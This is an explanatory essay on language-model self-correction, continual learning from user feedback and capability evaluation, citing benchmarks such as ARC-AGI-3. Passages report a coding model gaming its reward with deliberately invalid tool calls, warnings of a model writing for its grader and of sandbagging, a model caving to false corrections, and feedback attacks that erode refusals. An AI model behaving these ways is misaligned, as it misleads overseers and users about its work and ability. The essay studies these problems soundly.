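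The case shows that these two products don't completely block visible correction, since any effective filter would have stopped a reply full of "oops" and "hold on". Training could still have made corrections less frequent, because an error this obvious could prompt a correction even in a model that rarely makes them.

It also gives companies a reason to dislike visible correction. One Reddit post about a chatbot's replies to the question gained more than 18,000 upvotes, and news sites described the replies as meltdowns. A confident wrong answer would have attracted much less attention. This incentive exists whether or not any company has reasoned this way, and the link to any product decision is again an inference.

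Van der Meulen also suspected that the question led ChatGPT to answer without reasoning, presumably because it looks easy. An anonymous Hacker News user reported getting the right answer after nearly two minutes from what seems to have been GPT-5's reasoning mode. This is one anecdote, and the model may have searched the web in that time. If the report is accurate, the same product either struggled in its visible answer or spent nearly two minutes on the problem before answering, depending on the mode.

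Later models don't seem to have the problem. Opper's *Is there a seahorse emoji?* put the question to five models, including GPT-5.4, and all five answered no. They may have learned the answer from the publicity, so this isn't evidence that they are better at correcting themselves.

### Withheld, or moved to before the answer

When a product's answers show few corrections, the company may be holding back the model's ability to correct itself, or the model may be correcting itself before the answer begins. For the newest models, the documentation mostly supports the second explanation. Thinking is off by default on Claude Opus 4.8 and several earlier models, but on by default on the Claude 5 models and later ones. Developers can't turn it off on Claude Fable 5.2 or Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol reject the "none" setting for reasoning. Companies would probably not require reasoning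 in their best models if they wanted to keep self-correction out of their products.

These settings apply to developers who build on the models, and a company's own app may work differently. Even when reasoning is compulsory, the amount of checking can vary, because effort levels differ and Claude can skip thinking on requests that seem simple. Anthropic presents effort as a trade-off between thoroughness and the number of tokens used. A product that uses a low setting to save time or money does withhold some correction, and the company knows it is giving up some accuracy. But a low setting limits all the benefits of reasoning, and nothing in the documentation singles out self-correction.

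Visible corrections would be rare whether models now correct themselves before answering or products hold the ability back, so counting them can't show how much ability remains unused. The errors left in finished answers would be more informative. Researchers could give a model its usual amount of reasoning, then have it check the result with the same amount again, and compare this with a fresh attempt of equal length. If models already correct themselves before answering, the extra check should find little that a fresh attempt wouldn't. If products are holding the ability back, the check should fix many errors and make few right answers wrong.

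In tests by Saadat and Nemzer, Gemini 3 Pro made few but selective corrections when asked "Are you sure?" This hints that some errors it could repair remain in its initial answers. But the tests included no fresh attempt for comparison.

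## Why a user's correction does not change the model's weights

An assistant can accept a correction in one conversation and repeat the mistake in another, because the correction does not change its weights. Suppose a user asks for third-quarter sales, and the assistant assumes that the company's financial year starts in January. The user replies that it starts in April, and the assistant redoes the figures. In a new conversation the next day, the assistant may assume January again.

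Training software could change the weights after every correction, and researchers have known how to do this since at least 2010. The decision not to do it may be the clearest case of a company holding self-correction back, but that depends on how well such training works.

### Conversation, memory note or weights

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues) distinguishes three ways for an AI system to keep learning after release. A correction can stay in the conversation, where the model rereads it before writing each new token. Software can also save the correction outside the model, as a note such as "financial year starts in April", and insert the note into later conversations, as the memory features of ChatGPT and Claude do. Finally, training can change the weights, so that the model uses April as the start of the financial year without a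 note.

A weight change can apply to the model everyone shares or to an adapter, a small set of extra weights that belongs to one user.

| Where the correction is | How long it lasts | Whom it affects | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Until the conversation ends | One user | Start a new conversation |
| Memory note | Until someone deletes it | One user, or a team that shares notes | Edit or delete the note |
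| Personal adapter | Until later training overwrites it | One user | Go back to an earlier copy of the adapter |
| Shared weights | Until later training overwrites it | Every user | Go back to an earlier version for everyone |

A note is much easier to fix than a model's weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that people can delete a harmful document but don't know how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights.

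Notes may also be good enough. According to a view presented on the Dwarkesh Podcast, weight updates may prove unnecessary because a model might one day hold six months of experience on a job in the text it reads. A note already works for a fact like the start of the financial year, but it works less well for a preference that a user can't easily put into words, such as the taste behind hundreds of small edits to a draft.

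### Dynamic evaluation

The classic way to train a model during use is dynamic evaluation. As new text arrives, software measures how badly the model predicted it and adjusts the weights:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient of the loss on the new text

The loss is the average of −ln p over the new tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The gradient measures how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. The update multiplies the gradient by the learning rate, η, which sets the size of the step, and subtracts the result from the weights to move them in the direction that lowers the loss. If the next token is "April" and the model gave it a probability of 2%, the loss on that token is 3.9. An update that raised the probability to 20% would lower the loss to 1.6.

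This rule trains the model on all the new text, including the mistakes. In the example, the transcript contains the assistant's assumption about January and then the user's correction. Training on all of it makes both more likely, so the model could learn to assume January and then predict a correction. Software that learns from corrections therefore has to select which words to train on, as Wu and colleagues did with injected errors.

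*Dynamic Evaluation*, a page on Gwern's website, credits Mikolov and colleagues with introducing the method in 2010 for recurrent networks, an older kind of language model. It attributes the method's later decline to a preference for models that are simple to deploy, the rise of cloud services, and an emphasis on serving many requests over answering each one well. Those are product reasons, but the page gives no evidence for them.

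*Revisiting Dynamic Evaluation* (Rannen-Triki, Bornschein et al., 2024) tested the method on transformers with 150 million to 1 billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards. The researchers trained the models on web text, then on old books, and had them predict 100 more books (11.8 million tokens). In a typical result, the average loss was 2.26 with fixed weights and 2.23 with dynamic evaluation. Resetting the weights at the start of each book lowered it to 2.20, although the paper's totals imply a figure closer to 2.22.

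These gains are small. A drop from 2.26 to 2.23 means the model gave the actual next token about 3% more probability on average. The adapted model often needed thousands of tokens to show a clear advantage, while a user's correction may be only a dozen tokens long. The benefit of resetting also shows that training on one book could hurt predictions on the next. Just after a new book began, the continuously trained model often did worse than the fixed one.

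Adaptation helped more when the new text differed more from what the model had trained on, and it let smaller models compete with larger ones. Rannen-Triki and colleagues suggest that weights are better for storing style and topic, and that the text in front of the model is better for details. For example, a user's taste in prose would be stored in the weights, while the start date of their financial year would go in a note the model reads. But they measured how well models predicted text, so their results don't show whether a model would stop repeating a mistake after a user corrected it.

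### Gwern's case for learning from each correction

Gwern (2026) argues in *Guardian Angels* that teaching an assistant is pointless because a user's corrections "do not feed back into frozen weights", so users stop trying. Saved instructions help only a little, because each one takes up space in the model's context window and may backfire. Gwern proposes giving each person a model that learns from their writing, asks when it is unsure, and trains on the answers.

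Users could make far fewer corrections if those corrections lasted. Suppose an assistant makes 20 different mistakes for a user, each once a week. With fixed weights and no notes, the user makes 1,040 corrections a year. If every correction lasts, the user makes 20 in total. Even if each correction has only a 50% chance of lasting, the user makes an average of two per mistake, or 40 in total.

This assumes that learning never creates new mistakes. If a correction removes a recurring mistake with probability s and creates b new ones on average, the number of mistakes changes by

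b − s

per correction, so it falls only if b is less than s. Reconsidering an answer involves a similar balance between repairing wrong answers and spoiling right ones. The difference is that a bad change to the weights carries over into later conversations.

Gwern expects b to be small, but founded a startup to build these models and so has a stake in the answer. *Guardian Angels* describes a prototype planned for summer 2026 and gives no results from it.

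### Learning from use in 2026

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) is the most direct attempt to turn users' corrections into better weights. Its method relies on the fact that a model can often improve its answer after seeing the user's complaint. In one example, a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that it should have said only yes or no.

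The software gives the model the original question again, this time with the objection attached as a hint. It doesn't need a new answer. It only recomputes how likely the model finds each token of the old answer, and scores the token with

A = ln(probability with the hint / probability without it)

For example, suppose the hint lowers the probability of "water" from 60% to 6%. The score is then ln 0.1, or about −2.3. Training makes tokens with negative scores less likely and tokens with positive scores more likely, so the model learns to answer as it would if the complaint were already in its context.

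The researchers trained four models on 14,000 logged conversations between real users and older chatbots. Qwen3-8B improved from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, and from 83.9% to 85.0% on a test of following exact instructions. Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on hard maths and coding prompts.

The better behaviour comes from the model itself and would normally disappear with the conversation, which gives some support to the idea of an unused ability. However, the user's message often supplies the error signal, which is what models most often lack. The main tests also measured general quality after training on many people's conversations, not whether a particular mistake came back for the person who had corrected it.

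The coding company Cursor already trains products on live use. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. In a simplified version of its reward, a suggestion earns 0.75 if the user accepts it and −0.25 if the user rejects it, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

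0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should stay silent when p is below 25%. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Collecting the data for each training step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor computes rewards from billions of tokens of user interactions, updates all the weights, and tests the result before release. In a comparison between groups of users, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

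So at least one company does quickly update its model's weights in response to users' reactions. But all users share each new version, which stays fixed until the next one. A programmer who corrects Composer in the morning may be using different weights by the evening, yet those weights may not reflect the correction, because it was one signal among a huge number.

### Learning the wrong lesson

Training on users' reactions can also teach a model to avoid penalties without doing better work. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty for failure by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the reward. A personal model that trained itself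 every night would have no engineers watching for such problems.

Kongsilp (2026, *Learning through Discernment*) studied nightly training over much longer periods. Small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, did 30 tasks a day for simulated users. Each night, software trained an adapter on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successes. Kongsilp ran 127 of these simulations, some covering a year, and varied the judge.

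When the model judged its own work, it improved at first and then declined. Kongsilp also tried a separate model that read the user's reaction. One version mistook polite remarks, such as thanks for trying, for approval, and three of its five lives collapsed after the first night of training. A more careful version kept four of five lives close to the results of a perfect judge for two weeks. By day 60, its results had fallen to the level of self-judging because its lessons were too few, though still mostly correct.

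In a customer-service test, the simulated customers couldn't see whether the agent had done what they asked. The careful judge read their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which customers had thanked the agent. Across 97 of the two-week runs in an online shop, a higher share of failures among the lessons strongly predicted a worse final model (rank correlation −0.81). The models were very small and the users were simulated, so the exact rates may not apply to a large commercial model. Such a model would probably still have trouble telling good attempts from bad ones, since much larger models also miss many of their own errors.

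Users' corrections can be wrong. When Saadat and Nemzer told Claude Sonnet 4.5 "You are wrong!", it abandoned 71% of its right answers. Because its weights were fixed, these new mistakes did not carry over into later conversations. If the model had trained on the exchanges, it might have given the wrong answers later, even when no user challenged it.

Even a correct correction can be applied too broadly. From the exchange about April, a model might learn that this company's financial year starts in April, that every company's does, or that it should ask before assuming. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) treats deciding when each change should apply as a separate problem that a learning system has to solve. A note keeps the user's wording, so the model can work out the correction's scope each time it reads the note, whereas a weight update fixes the scope in advance, in a form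 that nobody can read.

Some users would also deliberately teach a shared model wrong things. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* warns that if a model updated after all feedback, people could easily make it racist. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a subtler attack, in which a series of harmless-looking chemistry questions gradually weakens a model's refusals. Personal adapters would protect other users from this but would also give an attacker a private copy to work on.

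### Forgetting and privacy

New training can damage old abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. According to *Prosaic Continual Learning*, updating weights during use usually causes either this forgetting or changes too small to matter. Gwern considers the problem largely solved, because large models have spare capacity and developers can mix a little old data into the new, which might add as little as 5% to the cost. But Transformer reports some evidence that larger models forget more.

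The two claims may rest on different tests. Cursor's repeated updates show that forgetting needn't prevent a shared model from improving. But Cursor trains on enormous batches and checks each version for regressions. An adapter that learns from one person's few corrections has much less data and may not have such a check. Kongsilp's models replayed recent lessons every night but still deteriorated.

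Privacy concerns make it harder to train on users' conversations, whether the training updates a shared model or a personal adapter. A shared model trained on the conversation about sales might later reveal company information to a stranger. A personal adapter avoids this, but it concentrates a user's private information in weights the user can't inspect. Gwern would not want to keep such a model on an ordinary cloud server, and thinks most people would not want to run their own. *Guardian Angels* suggests tamper-proof remote servers with encrypted connections, but someone would have to offer these as a product before many people could use them.

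### The cost of a separate model for each user

Storage is a weak reason not to offer personal weights. The usual adapter, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), keeps a large weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. For a matrix with m rows and n columns, a LoRA of rank r has r(m + n) parameters.

A rank-16 adapter on all seven weight matrices in each of the 32 layers of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B adds 41.9 million parameters. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix needs 16 × (4,096 + 4,096), or 131,072, and the seven matrices in a layer, which vary in size, need 1,310,720. At two bytes per parameter, the adapter takes up 84 MB per user, or 84 TB for a million users. Full copies of the model would take up about 16 GB each, or 16,000 TB for a million users. Larger models and higher ranks need bigger adapters, but 84 MB is no more than the size of a short video, and companies already store short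 videos for millions of people.

A model normally processes text in one forward pass. Updating its weights as it runs, known as dynamic evaluation, adds a backward pass to calculate the gradient. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so Gwern estimates that dynamic evaluation costs more than three times as much as normal use. At the current rate, falling prices would offset a threefold increase in about a year.

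The remaining obstacle is how companies serve their models. One set of weights can process many users' requests in a batch, which spreads the work of loading the weights across all of them. Fixed shared weights are therefore convenient for providers and help keep the price of an answer down. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* explains that giving each user separate weights would lose this efficiency and require either separate computation or new techniques. It predicts that weight updates will appear first where many people can share them, or where a business will pay for its own version.

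### When the tested model is no longer the one in use

Fixed weights also let researchers say which model they have studied. Tsui's comparison of the same error in two chat roles requires identical weights in both. If the model had learned from the first trial, that learning, rather than the role, could explain a different answer in the second. Another laboratory also couldn't repeat the experiment unless someone had saved the weights from that day.

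Safety tests also depend on the weights staying fixed. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates this with CodeBot, an imaginary programming assistant that refuses to write malware when evaluators test it before release. CodeBot then learns from its users. Many of those who object to a refusal have a legitimate reason, such as testing their own company's security, so the model gradually learns to refuse less. After six months, the test report no longer describes how the model behaves, even though nobody has attacked it.

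Cursor's method avoids much of this, because the company can test one shared version before each release. Personal weights would make testing very hard. If a basic set of tests took ten minutes on one machine, testing a million adapters once would take about 167,000 machine-hours, and the results would be out of date after the next night's training.

Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that nobody can test every version. They propose running copies of a learning system through long simulated periods of use before release, pausing the learning at intervals to measure how the system has changed. Developers would then use these records to predict how a deployed copy will change. The proposal is untested, and they acknowledge that small differences in experience might grow until the predictions fail.

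The safety argument for fixed weights has limits, though. Memory notes and long conversations also change how a system behaves after testing, and companies released memory features anyway. Notes are easier to inspect and remove than weight changes, so the risk is probably smaller, but developers have evidently not strictly required systems to stay unchanged.

### Withheld or unsolved

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks developers could keep training a model throughout its use but don't because it is inconvenient and wouldn't improve performance much without more focused research. He made the point in a discussion of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's argument that current models can't learn on the job. Greenblatt sees two main weaknesses in current models: they learn too little from each example, and their assessments of their own work are unreliable, especially once training pushes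 them to look successful. He considers both matters of degree and expects them to improve.

The later evidence fits this view fairly well. Cursor showed that frequent updates are feasible, and the gains it reported for Composer were mostly a few percent. The tricks Cursor's model used and the decline of Kongsilp's self-judging models both reflect a failure to tell good work from bad. The same failure limits correction within a conversation, so training during use doesn't remove the problem of noticing errors.

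Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, doubts that such updates would amount to real continual learning. By that he means building new ways of understanding, as a person does over 20 years in a career, rather than just keeping track of more information. He imagines giving linear algebra textbooks to a language model whose training data contained nothing about the subject. He predicts that the model couldn't build on what it read, because every new token would come from the same weights, which never learned the basic concepts.

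He thinks training the model on its own conclusions wouldn't solve this, because some would be wrong, and training would make those permanent and lead to further mistakes. He expects someone to invent real continual learning eventually, but with a different kind of learning algorithm.

Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment. One critic replied that a model can write explanations for itself that later steps can build on, so fixed weights might not be a strict limit. Byrnes's standard is also much higher than most users need. Remembering that the financial year starts in April requires no new concepts, and an adapter could be very useful even if it never made the assistant an expert in mathematics. However, Byrnes's warning about permanent mistakes applies even to modest learning, and Kongsilp's results are consistent with it.

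Companies appear more interested in developing this ability than in hiding it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that continual learning may be less difficult than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas has predicted a satisfying solution in 2026, according to Transformer. Google researchers have published designs in which parts of a model keep learning during use. In one test, a modified Llama model learned two rare languages in turn and kept most of the first, while a model trained with the ordinary method lost it. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that this work probably just makes models forget a little less. Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* features the founders of Engram, a startup that wants to put a team's knowledge directly into a model's weights.

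A language model can have a latent ability to repair an answer, but it can't change its own weights, which requires separate training software. Developers choose to leave that software off between releases, partly for convenience. But this choice would hold back a working form of self-correction only if the software could reliably identify which corrections to learn and how widely to apply them, and so far it can't.

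## What unused self-correction means for measuring capability

A test score comes from running a model with a particular prompt, token limit, set of tools and reasoning setting. If the model could correct some of its errors but doesn't under those conditions, the score describes how it behaves there and understates what it can do. People deciding whether to rely on the model's answers mostly need to know how it behaves, while people worried about misuse need to know what it can do.

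### Default, elicited and trainable capability

A model's default capability is what it achieves with the settings an ordinary user gets. Its elicited capability is the best it achieves with the same weights when testers choose the prompt, tools, token budget and reasoning mode. Its trainable capability is the best it could achieve if someone also trained it further within a given budget.

Most experiments on self-correction fit one of these levels. The word "Wait" raised Qwen3-32B's repair rate on planted errors from 4.6% to 79.1% without changing the weights, so that gain was elicited. SCoRe's gains required changing the weights, so they show what was trainable.

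It can be hard to tell an unused ability from a new one, because a gain from training may only restore what the model could already do in another setting. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016% of the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small open model. With its thinking mode on, the unedited model repeated itself until it hit a limit of 32,768 tokens on 93% of 500 competition maths problems. After the edit it did so on 33.1%, and its score rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

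The edit mainly repaired a broken thinking mode rather than adding a new ability, since the unedited model already scores 44% to 52% with thinking off, which is its default. A tester who had tried only the thinking mode would have badly underestimated the model and then given the edit too much credit.

### What a failed attempt can show

In 2020, Gwern wrote about the problem of testing GPT-3, an early OpenAI model: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." The software picks tokens partly at random, so each answer is one of many the model might have given. One correct proof shows that the model can write that proof, but a failed attempt may only reflect a poor prompt or an unlucky sample.

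A model's failure can be repeatable and still result from the test setup. A commenter in *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* points out that software can be set to remove randomness by always taking the likeliest token, and that on some prompts this leads to a wrong answer. The model will then give that answer every time the test is run, even if sampling several answers and ranking them would almost always find the right one.

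Failures do carry some information. If a model fails n times in a row under one setup, its true success rate there is, with 95% confidence, at most about

3 / n

AE Studio saw no self-corrections in 7,892 trials without steering, which puts the rate below about 0.04%. That limit applies only to unsteered answers to ordinary questions. The study's largest model did recover in some steered responses.

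A success is also weak evidence when the answer is easy to guess. On a question with four options, a model guessing at random has a 99% chance of being right at least once in 16 attempts (1 − 0.75^16). Gwern's principle works best for answers that are hard to reach by luck, such as a long proof or a working program. A single repaired answer is rarely such strong evidence, because a fresh attempt might also have been right, so testing for self-correction requires measuring success rates.

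### When the tester supplies the knowledge

Testers can also overestimate a model's ability to correct itself by crediting it with their own knowledge of which answers are wrong. Several experiments described earlier have this weakness. Huang and colleagues found that earlier work had used the answer key to decide when to stop correcting, Tsui added "Wait" only after errors, and Chen and colleagues repeated only claims that were wrong.

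Telling a model that its answer is wrong helps most when there are few possible answers to guess from. But it helps even when guessing is hopeless, because noticing errors is the hardest part of self-correction for models.

Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, showed early on how a hint in a prompt can mislead. He tested a prompt that invited GPT-3 to answer "Yo be real" to nonsense questions and "I don't know" where appropriate. GPT-3 also answered "Yo be real" to some meaningful questions, and "I don't know" to many quite easy ones. If he had tested only nonsense questions, the prompt might have seemed to reveal a hidden ability to recognise them.

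Trying many prompts and reporting the best one inflates a score as well. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% with each of 20 prompts, and a tester measures each on 100 questions. The standard error is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04

or four points. The highest of 20 independent measurements will on average be about 1.9 standard errors too high, so the best prompt will appear to score between 87% and 88%. If all the prompts use the same questions, their errors are partly shared and the inflation is smaller. Choosing the prompt on one set of questions and reporting its score on another avoids the problem.

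Models may also respond to the test itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, warns that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. He also warns of sandbagging, in which a model performs below its ability. Writing for the grader would make a score too high and sandbagging would make it too low, for reasons that have little to do with whether the model can repair its errors.

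A fair test of self-correction sends the same neutral request after both right and wrong answers, and compares the result with a fresh attempt. Similarly, The Decoder reports that ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI tests, bases its official scores on one standard software setup without provider-specific settings, so that models can be compared fairly.

### ARC-AGI-3: one model, 30 points apart

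ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into unfamiliar two-dimensional games without telling it the rules or the goal. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people. The model runs inside a harness, software that controls what it can see and remember during the test. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard harness and 100% with an adapter that lets it keep its reasoning from one move to the next. ARC Prize's *Results* lists the 100% score.

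Other models show similar gaps. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% on the standard harness and 97.5% with an adapter. Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness with 81.2%, so the setup also affects which model ranks first.

Most of the gap seems to come from memory, though it could easily be mistaken for an unused ability to self-correct. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how this happened with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It could still see its past moves and brief notes, but the harness dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

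OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the software summarise old messages instead of deleting them. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

The most detailed comparison is for GPT-6 Astra, the version before 6.2. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its score and the total cost of the run at each level of reasoning effort:

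| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapter for OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and no reasoning, far more than it scored on the standard harness with maximum reasoning. Corrections in its hidden reasoning therefore probably don't explain its higher scores, because turning reasoning off should then have removed most of the gain. Extra reasoning helped a lot on the standard harness, perhaps because it let the model reconstruct information it had lost, but it made almost no difference once the model could retain that information.

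Memory and self-correction overlap because a model can't find the mistake in a plan that is no longer in its context, so the harness may have suppressed some corrections. But the games also respond to every move, and a model often gives up a false rule just after the game has contradicted it, which is correction with outside feedback. In another harness, which let it run code, Astra wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened in the game.

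No one has published a figure for the share of the gap that comes from self-correction. Researchers could get closer to one by reading the models' notes and counting how often a model records a false rule under each harness, and how often it drops that rule before anything in the game contradicts it.

The best systems built for these contests do include a correction step. ARC Prize made refinement loops, in which a system repeatedly revises its answer, the theme of its review of the 2025 contest. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of visual puzzles. Separate agents write and test programs that solve a puzzle, and a "refiner" then inspects their solutions and revises the answers. Frieder credits the score to many complementary choices, including training and how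 the system runs the model, rather than to any single component. The programs' test results also give the refiner evidence that a model rereading its own answer wouldn't have.

Mixing up the two harnesses can distort comparisons between models too. On the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored at best 62.7%, a gain of 55 points. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how people instead compared Sol's 7.8% with the 99.9% Astra scored on the other harness, which suggests a gain of 92 points.

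### Humanity's First Exam: right once and right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models get easy questions right every time, whereas ARC-AGI-3 tests how well they learn something new. Its 544 questions form 136 families, each with four versions of the same task, such as counting the mugs in a picture or following a simple rule for rearranging letters. The Google team ran every question six times on 18 models, with no tools and no second turn.

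Their strictest measure is the chance that a model gets all four versions right four times each, or 16 right answers out of 16. The five best models averaged 85.8% on it, although each was right at least 95.6% of the time on a single try:

| Model | Right on one try | Right at least once in four tries | All 16 answers in a family right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 92.4% |
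| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 80.5% |

Part of the drop is arithmetic. If each of GPT-6.2 Astra's answers had the same independent 97.8% chance of being right, all 16 would be right only 70% of the time. The model did much better than that because its errors fall mostly on a few questions that it nearly always gets wrong.

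Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail these tasks for lack of ability, since the models get at least one of the 16 answers right in nearly every task family. That standard is generous because a model can meet it by solving one version of a task while failing another every time. Counting the mugs in one picture doesn't prove that a model can count them in a harder one.

The middle column of the table is more useful for judging self-correction, because it shows how often a right answer turns up in repeated attempts at the same question. A perfect judge that picked the right answer whenever it appeared in any of four attempts would raise the top five models' accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.4 points. It would raise the accuracy of GPT-6 Luna, a much weaker model, by 10.6 points, from 74.8% to 85.4%. These gains aren't a strict upper limit, because reviewing an answer might find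 errors that repeated attempts don't. But they suggest that the best models have little unused ability on these questions, at least of the kind that shows up as occasional right answers.

Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the strict measure came from questions that a model got wrong in all six runs. The other half came from questions it got right in some runs and wrong in others. Unused self-correction is more likely to be found in this second group, although a second look would not fix all of those errors and might fix some in the first group.

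How much a model can correct also depends on the kind of error. Visual mistakes, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a position, made up 73% of the wrong answers. When Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort went from low to high, its score on the strict measure rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on maths and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks. This is probably because a model can check a sum by redoing it, but can't find a mistake in its description of a picture by rereading the description.

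Kelly and colleagues attribute the gains on text to reasoning that catches mistakes. They didn't count corrections, so the gains could also come from reasoning that avoids mistakes in the first place. Extra reasoning also doesn't always help. Gemini 4 Neon scored 85.8% with an average of 9,852 reasoning tokens and 86.8% with an average of 787.

A small group of errors comes closest to showing unused self-correction. An AI judge reviewed one wrong answer from each of the 1,492 model-question pairs that produced any. In 132 cases, the model slipped while carrying out a simple text procedure, and in 42 of these it worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote a different final answer. The right answer was already in the reply, so even a quick check should have caught the mistake. These 42 cases make up about 3% of the failures, and most of the slips came from the smallest models.

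That 3% is only the most obvious part. In another 8% of wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question and overlooked a changed detail, which a second reading might well reveal. The test didn't include a request to look again, so nobody knows how often it would. The judge also found that Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of their failures, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. This could mean that Anthropic's models notice more of their errors, or just that they hedge more. The judge didn't examine right answers, so the figures don't show which explanation is correct.

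These questions also aren't typical of everyday use. The team kept only questions that had already caused some model to fail, so the error rates are probably higher than on a random sample of simple tasks.

### What safety rules ask for

Safety evaluators try hard to elicit a model's abilities because, for them, missing a dangerous ability is worse than overestimating one. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. In July 2025, the European Commission published a more detailed, voluntary code of practice. Companies that sign it agree to limit how much their tests underestimate a model's abilities by, for example, adjusting how much computation the model gets, adding tools, improving prompts and fine-tuning. Their tests should at least match what a realistic attacker could do with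 the model and how people will normally use it.

In guidelines issued in 2024, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asks testers to look for spurious failures, which modest further work on the model or its tools would remove. METR also recommends a safety margin, since others may find better methods after the test. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute published a protocol for treating the search for better ways to elicit a model's capabilities as an experiment in its own right.

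An unused ability to self-correct is a likely cause of spurious failures. If a model fails a task because of an arithmetic mistake it would have fixed if asked to check its work, the failure is weak evidence about how dangerous the model could be. But a tester who looks only for spurious failures will inflate the score. Successes need the same scrutiny, because some will have come from lucky guesses or hints in the prompt.

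How to score a refusal depends on what the test is for. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of the requests in Humanity's First Exam, and Kelly and colleagues counted those refusals as failures, which makes sense for harmless questions. In a test for dangerous abilities, evaluators can't tell from a refusal whether the model could have done the task, and an attacker may find a way around the refusal.

### A reporting table for one model

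A single score can't serve all these purposes, but a short table could. The invented figures below show how it would work. They describe one model that gets 800 of 1,000 questions right by default. Each row compares the new answer with the default answer to the same question. Token use covers everything the model writes, as a multiple of the tokens in the default answer.

| Setup | Accuracy | Correction rate | Cave rate | Cost |
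|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 80.0% | n/a | n/a | 1 |
| Fresh attempt, for comparison | 80.0% | 15% | 3.75% | 2 |
| Neutral request to review | 81.0% | 25% | 5% | 2 |
| Same request, larger token budget | 85.0% | 45% | 5% | 6 |
| Reasoning mode | 90.0% | 60% | 2.5% | 11 |
| Outside feedback, such as test results | 93.6% | 70% | 0.5% | 4, plus the tests |

The fresh attempt shows how many answers change by chance. It corrects 30 of the 200 wrong answers and gets 30 of the 800 right ones wrong, so accuracy stays the same. Without this row, the 25% correction rate for the neutral request would look like much stronger evidence of self-correction than it is.

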